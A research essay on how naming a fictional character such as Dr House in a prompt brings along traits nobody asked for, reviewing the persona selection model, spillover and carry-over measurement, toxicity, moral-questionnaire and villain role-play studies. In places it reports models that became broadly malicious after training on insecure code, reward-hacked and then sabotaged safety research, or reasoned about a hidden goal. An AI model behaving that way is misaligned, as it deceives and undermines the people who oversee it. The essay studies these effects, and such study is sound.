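# What else comes along when users tell a model to play a named fictional character

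## How a character's name changes a model's answers, and how to measure what it brings

Persona prompting means telling an AI chatbot to answer as a persona, which can be any real, fictional or generic character, such as Sherlock Holmes, a pirate or a strict teacher. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. These models can imitate a very large number of characters. Some people write persona prompts for fun. Others name a famous character as shorthand for one quality they want in the answers, which can cause trouble because the character's other qualities may also show up.

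A user who wants blunt feedback on a business plan might type "answer like Dr House". Gregory House, the hero of the American television drama *House* (2004–2012), is a brilliant diagnostician who tells people exactly what he thinks of them. He also deceives patients, treats their consent as an obstacle, ignores hospital rules and insults his colleagues. The user has requested only one of his traits, bluntness. If the answers also turn contemptuous, recommend misleading an investor or dismiss a legal requirement, they show carried traits, which are qualities of the character that appear although nobody asked for them.

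Role-play researchers treat House as a package too. RoleBench, a collection of roles for testing how well models play characters, includes him among its 95 English roles. His profile in *From Facts to Personas* (2026) lists an "acerbic wit, misanthropic demeanor, and unorthodox approach to medicine", clashes with authority, an addiction and the catchphrase "Everybody lies". It does not include the word "blunt". When an instruction names a known character (a named-character prompt), the model has to infer which part of the package the user meant.

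### From text to characters, and from characters to the Assistant

In pre-training, the first phase of a model's training, developers feed the model a huge body of books, articles, code and forum threads and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model wrote that David gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict a continuation like that, a model needs to keep track of what each character knows and wants, as well as the grammar. Similarly, a model that has processed scripts, recaps and fan arguments about *House* will predict Dr. House's next line better if it represents his habits together, the sarcasm along with the lying.

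After pre-training, a model has no default character. To turn it into a chatbot, developers format the input as a script with turns for a User and an Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's turns. In early work, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant at the start of the input, and the model continued in the same style. Developers now also post-train the model, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The chatbot then speaks as the Assistant, a helpful character, unless something shifts it to another. *The Assistant Axis* describes this same default in several models.

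The Assistant keeps some traces of fiction. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock motive from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded that goal. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that human characters in stories can also shape the Assistant.

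A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, often where the user can't see them. The prompt becomes part of the text that the model continues, so after "You are Dr House", the most likely next lines are ones House might say. Typing the same words into the chat works the same way. A prompt leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The effects of fine-tuning remain when the prompt is gone.

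### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues published a theory that combines these steps, *the persona selection model*, and credited many earlier writers for the idea. They state it formally in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including many candidate versions of the Assistant, such as helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Post-training acts as evidence, with each training example adding weight to the versions that would have given that reply and taking weight from the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the wording of the conversation continue to affect which version appears. Under this theory, one predicts a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

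From this follows the prediction that matters for Dr House. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from a group that studies how malicious personas arise, describes personas as "bundles of traits which are correlated in pretraining data". A cue for one trait in a bundle should therefore make the others more likely. In symbols, for a trait t and a set of possible personas p:

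P(t | cue) = Σ P(t | p) × P(p | cue)

The chance of seeing the trait is the average of each persona's chance of showing it, weighted by how strongly the cue points to that persona. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "be blunt" puts 70 per cent of the weight on frank mentors, who deceive in 2 per cent of their answers, and 30 per cent on cynics, who deceive in 20 per cent. The plain request then yields deception in 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 per cent of answers. If "Dr House" points almost entirely to one man who deceives in 40 per cent of his answers, using the name instead of the adjective raises the rate of deception by nearly 33 percentage points.

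That application is an inference, because Marks and colleagues built the theory to explain the Assistant, and most of their evidence comes from training. For example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to slip security holes into code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the model began to express wishes to harm humans or take over the world. This pattern, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. According to the theory, someone who sabotages code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general, so the examples make malicious versions of the Assistant more likely. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, describes a similar case. Claude, trained to cheat on coding tasks, went on to sabotage safety research, and the wider effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked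 for the cheating, a technique called inoculation prompting.

Two milder cases are closer to playing a fictional character. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. Another model was trained only to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but it behaved like the evil one when the prompt said the year was 1984, when the first film takes place.

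Measurements of a model's internal activity connect training to prompting. This activity consists of long lists of numbers that represent the text so far while the model writes. To find a trait there, researchers write pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its opposite, record the activity under both, and take the difference, which is called a trait direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses five such pairs and 20 questions per trait, then tests on 20 new questions. Adding the direction to the activity while the model writes, which is called steering, strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all move a model along the same trait directions. Experiments on fine-tuning would otherwise have little bearing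 on a user who only types a name.

### How complete the theory is

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent person across all contexts, that a model always stays in character, or that its imitation is accurate. They also leave open whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, is that the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, is that the model runs characters much as a computer runs programs and has no aims at all. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for instance towards whichever one keeps users engaged.

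For named characters, a more important possibility is that one persona may be acting another. If "answer like Dr House" makes the Assistant do an impression, the answers could be sarcastic but as honest as the Assistant's usually are. If the name instead replaces the Assistant with House, the answers should reflect his own attitude to honesty. The theory allows both, and they imply very different amounts of deception carried over from the character.

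One experiment hints that the Assistant persona persists even when the model is writing someone else's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability exercise (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails), and had the model complete the result. Although the Assistant was not speaking, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many variants of the test, the same model before post-training split roughly evenly. One explanation they offer is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, perhaps including every persona. If so, they would limit the traits that a character's name brings with it. But completing a coin toss in a user's message is very different from playing House at length.

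A sharper criticism came from a reader of *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless but otherwise decent, so the theory could have explained the result equally well if the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless. To be convincing, it would need to make surprising predictions in advance. A co-author replied that the training examples looked egregious rather than careless, and that nobody could have explained the opposite result with the bird names. The reader disputed the first point, since hurried programmers do leave such holes, but largely conceded the second. The criticism still applies to Dr House, because either a thin impression or a thorough transformation would look natural afterwards. Anyone testing the theory on him should therefore write down the expected result first.

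Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) came closest to that kind of test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They took 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and power-seeking, and pushed three models towards each one using system prompts, examples in the prompt and two kinds of training. After each push they also scored the other traits, and they call any movement in those "spillover". Across 237 successful runs, the untargeted traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the targeted one.

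Forecasting which traits would change was hard. Known correlations between human personality traits matched the spillover from fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order and 0 is none. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. Some results were counterintuitive. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive, partly because it doesn't explain why different methods of pushing the same trait had different side effects.

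None of the study's 24 targets was a character, so it cannot show how much a character's name brings with it. It does give a reason to distrust guesses based on a character sheet. Spillover from system prompts looked much alike in the two models tested with them (0.83), so a measurement on one model may be a fair first guide to another.

### Measuring carry-over

Spillover compares a prompted model with an unprompted one. For a named character that comparison is too generous to the theory, since some of the change would have come with any request for bluntness. The quantity of interest is what the name adds. For an unrequested trait t:

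carry-over(t) = score of t under the character's name − score of t under the plain request "be blunt"

with bluntness itself equal in the two conditions.

The plain request for bluntness will probably produce some rudeness too. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) treats an instruction to show a single personality trait as a trigger for all the vocabulary and response patterns that go with the trait in text. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering, deliberately combines bluntness and rudeness by producing its trait "impolite" with an instruction to be "direct and blunt without concern for social niceties". The baseline should include the rudeness that comes with asking for bluntness, so that subtracting it leaves the part due to House.

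Matching bluntness matters because, in the spillover data, the harder Hunter and colleagues pushed the target trait, the further the other traits moved. If the House prompt produced bluntness of 90 out of 100 and the plain request only 60, part of any extra contempt would come from the extra bluntness. Researchers can correct for this by rewording the plain request ("be very blunt, do not soften anything") until the two bluntness scores agree.

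The model and the questions stay the same, and only the instruction changes. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) followed this pattern with an extraverted, a conscientious and a neutral assistant, and checked that sample answers showed the intended personality before any participant used one.

A second language model, called a model judge, usually scores each answer against a written rubric. Hunter and colleagues' judge first decided whether an answer offered any evidence about the trait. They discarded answers that did not, and the judge scored the rest from 0 to 100. Without the first step, comments on the layout of a business plan could receive a deception score of zero, which would be meaningless because the task gives House no occasion to deceive anyone. The questions therefore have to include some where lying would be convenient. The rubric also has to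 distinguish an answer in which House boasts of having lied to a patient, which is part of the portrayal, from one that misleads the user. When Hunter and colleagues rescored 1,200 answers with a second judge, the two judges agreed closely (0.92), but they checked only some of the scores against human raters.

Four prompts are enough for the basic experiment. All the scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Bluntness | Contempt for the user | Deception | Rule-breaking |
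|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| "Be blunt" | 80 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| "Answer like Dr House" | 81 | 40 | 17 | 26 |
| "Answer like Dr House, but stay honest and follow the rules" | 79 | 31 | 6 | 10 |

Bluntness is nearly equal in the last three rows, so the comparison is fair. Carry-over is 40 − 15 = 25 points for contempt, 17 − 5 = 12 for deception and 26 − 8 = 18 for rule-breaking. Comparing with the first row instead would have given 37 points for contempt and wrongly attributed to House 12 points that any blunt answer brings. The stated limit tested in the last row removes nearly all the carried deception and rule-breaking in this made-up case, leaving 1 and 2 points. It leaves 16 points of contempt because it did not cover contempt.

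Raw points can mislead near the ends of the scale. A 12-point rise more than triples a deception score of 5 but is a modest change from 50. To correct for this, Hunter and colleagues use a logit transformation, converting a score s to q = (s + 0.5)/101 and taking log(q/(1 − q)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100. They then divide by the spread of the scores to make traits comparable. If every answer scored exactly its row's average, the 12 points of carried deception in the table would come to 1.29 units before that division, and the 25 points of carried contempt to 1.31. On this scale, House's deception carries over about as strongly as his contempt. For rare but serious traits, the transformed figure is more useful, with the raw scores beside it so that readers can see how often the behaviour occurs.

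A positive carry-over doesn't show what in the prompt caused it. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered task performance even in the largest models. Hunter and colleagues found that models drift in characteristic directions regardless of the target trait. Any fictional name might make a model slightly more likely to favour breaking rules. Running the same questions under the name of a mild, law-abiding character would show how much of the 18 points for rule-breaking is due to House and how much to role-play in general.

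The formula also covers only the traits that somebody thought to score. If House's name makes the model more casual about painkillers, a tester who scores only contempt, deception and rule-breaking will miss it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this with an automated procedure that proposes hypotheses about how a changed model differs from the original. The researchers tested it by giving a model a persona through the prompt and checking whether the procedure could identify the persona's trait from the answers.

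## Do personas change a model's ethics and biases? Toxicity tests and moral questionnaires

The early large tests of how personas change a model's other behavior used real people and social groups. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 personas through its system prompt. Sixty-nine were public figures, including dictators, politicians, journalists and athletes. Twelve were ordinary names from six countries, and nine were generic characters such as "a good person" and "a bad person". The prompt told the model to speak exactly like the person and to copy their writing style and choice of words, but it did not mention their opinions.

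The researchers then asked for a comment, usually a negative one, on more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, professions, races and genders. They collected five answers for each pairing of persona and subject, scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1 with a program called Perspective API, and kept the highest score. They also estimated how often the model answered requests for toxic material instead of declining.

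| Persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Athletes | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

The study is best known for a sixfold rise in toxicity, which matches its result for generic personas: "a terrible person" scored 0.64, against 0.11 with no persona. This plain description of bad character raised toxicity more than any category of famous names did. Dictators raised the score less than fourfold, and the boxer Muhammad Ali raised it about threefold.

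Toxicity varied widely among personas in the same category. Among male politicians, Nelson Mandela scored 0.13 and Richard Nixon 0.35. To see why, Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be good or bad. The "bad" ratings correlated with toxicity at 0.7. This fits the persona selection model, under which a request for Nixon's style also brings in whatever the language model associates with Nixon. ChatGPT invented the opinions it gave in character. Speaking as Steve Jobs, it called the European Union "a bureaucratic nightmare".

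The model was more toxic towards some groups than others, whichever persona it adopted. Averaged over all personas, toxicity was highest towards sexual orientations (0.33) and genders (0.31). Among races it ranged from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans, the reverse of the usual pattern of online abuse. The researchers suspect that human feedback during training had protected some groups better than others. A bias that appears under every persona comes from the model, and the persona only exposes it. When the model spoke as a dictator, it was harsher about countries associated with colonial power, although the question did not mention politics. This looked more like a trait that came with the persona.

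Most of these prompts asked for something bad, so part of the rise comes from the model complying more often with harmful requests. Even with the neutral wording "Say something about", more than 8 per cent of answers scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The model was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the numbers are out of date. None of the 90 personas was fictional.

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether personas make models give wrong answers, which users could miss more easily than toxic language. They assigned 19 identities, such as "a physically-disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican", to four models and gave them 24 sets of questions on subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and ethics. ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33 per cent lower when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied one, and the gap was significant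 on 23 of the 24 sets. Playing a religious person cut its accuracy in college chemistry by 69 per cent. Four in five identities lowered its score on at least one set. GPT-4-Turbo did better, but 42 per cent of the identities still lowered some of its scores.

As a control, the researchers told the model to play "a human". It scored the same as with no persona, so role-play alone did not cause the losses. When asked directly, the model answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability, but when playing a disabled person it declined a mathematics question on the grounds of disability. Such refusals made up 58 per cent of that persona's errors. The rest were ordinary mistakes that a user would have no reason to blame on the persona. Telling the model not to stereotype barely helped.

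Gupta and colleagues mention "You are Yoda" as a typical persona prompt, but they did not test Yoda or any other character. Their instructions also told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities, or to stay true to its characteristics, which is more than a user asks for when they want only Yoda's way of talking.

### Moral and political questionnaires

Later studies put moral questions to the model while it was in role. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard instrument from psychology. Its 30 items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate each from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered every item ten times under each of 100 written persona descriptions, which comes to 30,000 answers per model. The researchers then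 computed two quantities:

susceptibility = the spread of the 100 personas' average ratings on an item, averaged over all items

robustness = 1 ÷ the spread of repeated ratings by the same persona on the same item, averaged over all personas and items

Spread here means the standard deviation, so if half the personas rate an item 3 and the other half rate it 5, the spread is 1. Susceptibility was between about 0.66 and 1.04 for all 15 models, so a change of persona typically moved an answer by most of a point on a six-step scale. One persona raised the ratings for authority and purity, another raised those for loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered the ratings for all five foundations.

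Robustness, or how consistently a model answers in the same role, varied far more. Repeated ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same role differed by about 0.01 points, compared with about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. Robustness and susceptibility were unrelated across models (a correlation of −0.03), so a model can give almost the same answer every time it plays a character and still change its moral answers from one character to the next. Because robustness differs so sharply between developers' model families, Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines it, while susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training. They did not test either inference by varying a model's training.

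A susceptibility score also combines shifts in moral ratings that the prompt asked for with shifts that came along with the persona. If a persona description includes moral views, the model is following instructions when its ratings shift. The shift counts as coming along with the persona only if the description doesn't mention morals.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models a 62-statement political test under 200,000 personas, which were short descriptions of people's jobs, backgrounds and interests. They used the descriptions first as written and then with an explicit political label added. Without the label, the personas already spread the answers of the smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, over 14 to 35 per cent of the test's two-dimensional map. For models with 70 billion or more, the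 figure reached 49 per cent, so the same personas produced more political variety in the larger models. If that holds for famous characters, larger models will express more of a character's politics.

A right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-wing libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics.

Judging a concrete case is closer to what users ask of a chatbot than rating an abstract principle. For *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) chose 131 disputes on which human readers had split, all from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged the disputes under 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The models scored each dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

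Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects, and social class had no detectable effect. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left ones least. But personas changed how much blame the models assigned more than whom they blamed. In three of the four models, the average for every group still leaned toward blaming the narrator, as it did with no persona.

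Asking for a personality trait alone can change a model's moral judgments. Conscientious personas judged the narrator more harshly, while open and agreeable ones were more lenient. Someone who asks for a conscientious assistant probably wants careful work and has no view on how severely it should judge a family quarrel.

### The lazy police officer

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a workplace study, provides the clearest case of an unrequested trait changing along with a requested one. The researchers worked with psychologists and a police officer to write dilemmas from police work. Each dilemma offers six plausible actions, one for each trait in the HEXACO personality model, which includes honesty-humility and conscientiousness. The researchers expanded 20 expert scenarios into 4,000 and built detailed officer personas around eight types, including the tough cop,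 the nice cop and the lazy officer.

When playing the lazy officer, the model picked the honest option far less often than it did without a persona. The drop was 5.42 standard deviations, measured against the spread among personas. The next largest drop was 3.02, for an unconfident officer. The lazy officer persona also scored much worse on a separate test of emotional understanding, although being lazy does not mean being dishonest or insensitive.

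Several details weaken the result. Honesty fell for all eight types, including the nice cop and the service-minded professional, so some of the loss comes from playing any police officer. Across all personas, the share of honest choices fell from 32 to 21 per cent. The model also had to choose among six options, so a persona that chose one more often had to choose another less often. Despite its description, the lazy officer chose the conscientious action more often than the model without a persona. The lazy officer's score also rose on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A tester could therefore report that the lazy persona made the model less honest or more truthful, depending on the test.

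Each persona was also a long generated profile, with a scene from an officer's life, habits of speech and a psychological summary, any of which could have affected the choices. This detail makes the lazy officer more like Dr House, who is also a full character, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "lazy".

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

The main objection to the questionnaire studies is that a model's description of itself may have little to do with what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 chatbots by prompting them to be agreeable or self-controlled, then giving them personality questionnaires and tasks. One task measured how often a model changed its judgment of a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. In another, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn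 over in a game where good cards brought gains and bad ones brought losses.

The personas strongly affected the models' questionnaire answers but hardly changed their behavior on tasks. Models with an agreeable persona rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to the user only slightly more often, and not consistently. Models with a self-controlled persona took about the same risks as before, but rated themselves as less agreeable and less open. A tester who used only the questionnaire would have reported these last two changes as side effects of the persona, even though users might never see them in practice.

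Questionnaires designed for people may suit chatbots badly, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot habits, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the same models' ordinary answers. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. It was −0.14 for caution, even though the human ratings were most reliable for that quality. These models had no assigned persona, so the gap between self-description and behavior already exists in the default Assistant.

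In the same data, the self-descriptions of responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, agreed much better with model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). Contreras calls this suggestive, since it rests on one statistical test across 25 models. It still matters for anyone who scores personas with a model judge, because the judge and a questionnaire could agree with each other and both be wrong about what people see.

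The objection is strongest against items in which a model describes its own tendencies. It is weaker against the Reddit disputes, because a user who asks a chatbot who was in the wrong receives that kind of verdict. The gap can also hide harm as well as exaggerate it. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the stereotype about disability but then gave answers that reflected it.

### A surgical team with different chairs

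*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, October 2026), a clinical study, offers some contrary evidence because its personas changed decisions. It simulated a spine surgery department with seven AI agents. The team discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression caused by wear in the neck, and the agent acting as chair decided what to do. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word, changing only the prompts for the chair and its deputy.

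The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. The researchers wrote each persona in two versions. One gave rules of conduct, such as ruling quickly and rejecting objections briskly. The other described only character, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, and avoided words like "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay". They then separately measured each behaviour that psychologists would predict from such a leader.

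| Behaviour | No persona | Autocratic: rules | Autocratic: traits | Avoidant: rules | Avoidant: traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Warning signs left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% | – | – |
| Plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% | – | – |
| Family drawn into the decision | 0% | – | – | 78% | 7.5% |

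When the descriptions covered only character and didn't mention operating, the autocratic persona kept 57 per cent of its effect on immediate surgery and the avoidant persona kept 76 per cent. The consultative persona had no detectable effect on the decision in either version. Nearly every chair planned surgery eventually, so the personas mainly changed its timing.

Without rules, the model did not act out other parts of the personas. The autocratic description explicitly included a tendency to stop weighing evidence once the chair had formed a view. Yet this chair left no more warning signs unaddressed than one with no persona, and all its plans had a fallback. The avoidant description included spreading responsibility across as many people as possible, but the chair rarely passed the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues point out that each missing behaviour would break a norm of clinical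 practice. They suggest that safety training may suppress such behaviour, and that repeating the test on less thoroughly trained models would show whether it does.

The rules version also had an unrequested effect. The rules included instructions for the autocratic chair to be quick and keep its plan short, but none to ignore warning signs. Even so, the share of warning signs it left unaddressed rose by 22 percentage points. The rise came mostly from signs that appeared only in the discussion transcript. The researchers found no reliable difference for the serious signs that the program listed for the chair when it had to decide.

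In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. With no persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The real patient had that operation, kept getting worse, and later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

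If "Dr House" gives the same answer to a question three times, that consistency is little evidence that the answer is right. All three runs agreed in 85 per cent of cases under the autocratic rules, against 50 per cent with no persona. But when a chair decides to operate 93 per cent of the time, chance alone would make all three runs agree in about 81 per cent of cases.

The study is limited. It used 20 case summaries, a model judge coded the warning signs, and no clinician has yet graded the decisions. The autocratic and avoidant effects were similar when a second model played the chair and deputy on ten of the cases. The personas were also unnamed leadership styles. A famous character like House may behave more like the rules version, because the text a model learns from describes many specific things he does, such as lying to a patient or going behind a colleague's back, as well as what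 he is like. If so, his name could lead the model to break norms when a description of his temperament alone does not. No experiment described here has tested this.

### A character's name against a plain trait

A brief search found no study that measures carry-over directly by comparing a prompt that names a fictional character with one that just asks for a trait.

*Persistent Personas* (2025) uses fictional characters, but it supplies a written description with each name. It describes Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, as "charming and conceited" and willing to resort to manipulation and cruelty. If a model playing him manipulates someone, the cause could be what it learned about Gaston in training or the description it was given. The description of Michael Scott, the office manager from the American comedy *The Office*, likewise includes his inappropriate jokes and good heart.

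Deshpande and colleagues tested both names and plain descriptions, but did not pair each name with a matching description. For example, Nixon scored 0.35, but they did not test "a suspicious, combative politician", so we can't tell how much his name added to those adjectives. The moral, political, police and surgical studies used descriptions instead of famous names. They show that a persona can change judgements and some decisions, but not how much a name adds to a request for one trait.

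The simulated surgical department would suit the missing comparison well, since House is a doctor. Researchers could make "Dr House" the department's chair with no further description, and in other runs use an equally blunt but unnamed chair. They could then check whether House ignored more warning signs or ordered fewer tests for the same patients.

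## Heroes and villains: how much of a character's morality models play

Telling a chatbot to play Dr House can make its answers dishonest only if the model can portray a dishonest man. Developers train chatbots to be honest and considerate, and that training might keep a character's worse qualities out of the answers. Researchers who build role-playing systems treat this as a defect, because a villain who behaves well spoils the story, but a user who wants only House's bluntness would welcome it.

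Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested for the defect with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They started with a collection of scenes from well-known novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each character with traits from a list of 77 and one of four moral levels. For example, Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is a moral paragon, and Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king of *Game of Thrones*, is a villain. Only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the collection were villains, so the researchers drew 200 characters from each level, 800 in all, from 325 scenes.

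| Moral level | Description | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Virtuous, heroic, altruistic | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-intentioned, with personal flaws or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily being malicious | 2.71 |
| Villains | Actively try to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, named the character, and supplied a short profile and a scene. Joffrey's profile lists traits such as cruel, violent and sarcastic, and his scene puts him in a royal procession surrounded by a starving crowd. A model judge then looked for places where the performance did not fit the profile and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is:

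S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest severity, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has two lapses, of severity 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

The score measures how closely the portrayal matches a description. A villain can lose points for being too kind, but also for being stupid or cruel in the wrong way, so a low average doesn't show that models make villains nicer.

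Most of the drop in the table is between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. House fits the flawed-but-good description closely, and models played that level almost as well as they played heroes. Whatever makes models worse at playing villains may therefore have little effect on how they play House. His level could change with the scene, though, because the labels were based partly on what a character does in it. House lying to save a patient would probably count as flawed but good, and House lying to get painkillers as an egoist.

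Yi and colleagues argue that the models with the strongest safety training have the most trouble playing villains, and point to Claude Opus 4.1, which came 16th of 18. The rest of the ranking supports this only weakly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth, and the last two places went to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, neither of which Yi and colleagues single out as especially safe. GLM-4.6 came first with a score of 2.96. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier.

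The wording of the prompt hardly mattered. Villains scored 2.61 when the prompt began "You are the character of" and 2.60 when it began "You are playing the role of". If the Assistant can either imitate a character or be replaced by it, this change of wording doesn't switch it from one to the other. Letting the model reason before it answered also made little difference.

The profiles in this benchmark list each character's vices, so the scores can't measure carry-over of vices the prompt didn't request. They still suggest that carry-over is limited, because if a model underplays deceit when the prompt lists it, it probably won't portray it fully when the prompt contains only a name.

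### Shouting in place of scheming

In the longer preprint of the same study, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) broke the lost points down by trait. Among negative traits, models lost the most points on average when playing hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) villains. They lost somewhat fewer on cruel and arrogant villains (3.33). The researchers conclude that models struggle most with the behaviour that safety training discourages.

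The figures are less clear-cut than that conclusion. Each trait's penalty is an average over all the characters who have it, and 181 of the 200 villains are cruel, so the penalty for cruelty is close to the penalty for villains in general. The penalty for loyalty is harder still to explain, because safety training gives no obvious reason for a model to play loyalty badly. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than the deceitful ones, and even loyal paragons had 3.43.

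A scene between two fantasy villains shows more clearly what goes wrong. Maeve, an ancient queen and master manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original story, she tries to seduce him while changing her shape. When Claude Opus 4.1 played both parts, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6 gave the same pair calculated smiles and veiled provocations, and lost half as many points as Opus.

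Claude lost points for making two schemers too open as well as too angry. The judge deducted seven points for Maeve's snarling and Erawan's violence, and nine because Maeve gave away the location of a key and Erawan talked about his brother. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, which would produce both faults. They call the pattern common, but they illustrate it with this scene and don't count how often it happens.

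The lists of the best- and worst-played villains only partly fit the idea. Francis Begbie, the violent bully of *Trainspotting*, and Monsieur Bamatabois, a sarcastic dandy in *Les Misérables*, were among the best played. Kate, the cold manipulator of *East of Eden*, was among the worst played. But the word "manipulative" appears in the profiles of four of the five worst-played villains and three of the five best-played.

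If the pattern holds, it could mislead someone who names a character to get bluntness. A crude idea of bluntness consists of openness and aggression, so a model that can't manage a character's subtlety may drift towards them anyway. Miranda Priestly, the fashion editor in the film *The Devil Wears Prada*, is feared for remarks she makes in a near whisper, but a user who asks for notes on a draft in her manner could get shouting instead. A model playing House might be as insulting as he is, or more so, but leave out his calculated lies to patients.

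Such an answer would also make carry-over hard to interpret, because some of the extra hostility might come from the model's stock idea of a difficult person. Using a polite schemer as the control character might reveal this, but using a mild, law-abiding one wouldn't.

Models can still express bad values. In tests by Deshpande and colleagues, ChatGPT's toxicity rose sharply under several personas. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as eight toxic personas and consistently gave care and fairness low ratings. Deceiving another character takes more than rating fairness as unimportant, because the model has to keep a plan hidden over several turns.

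### A famous name helps early, if at all

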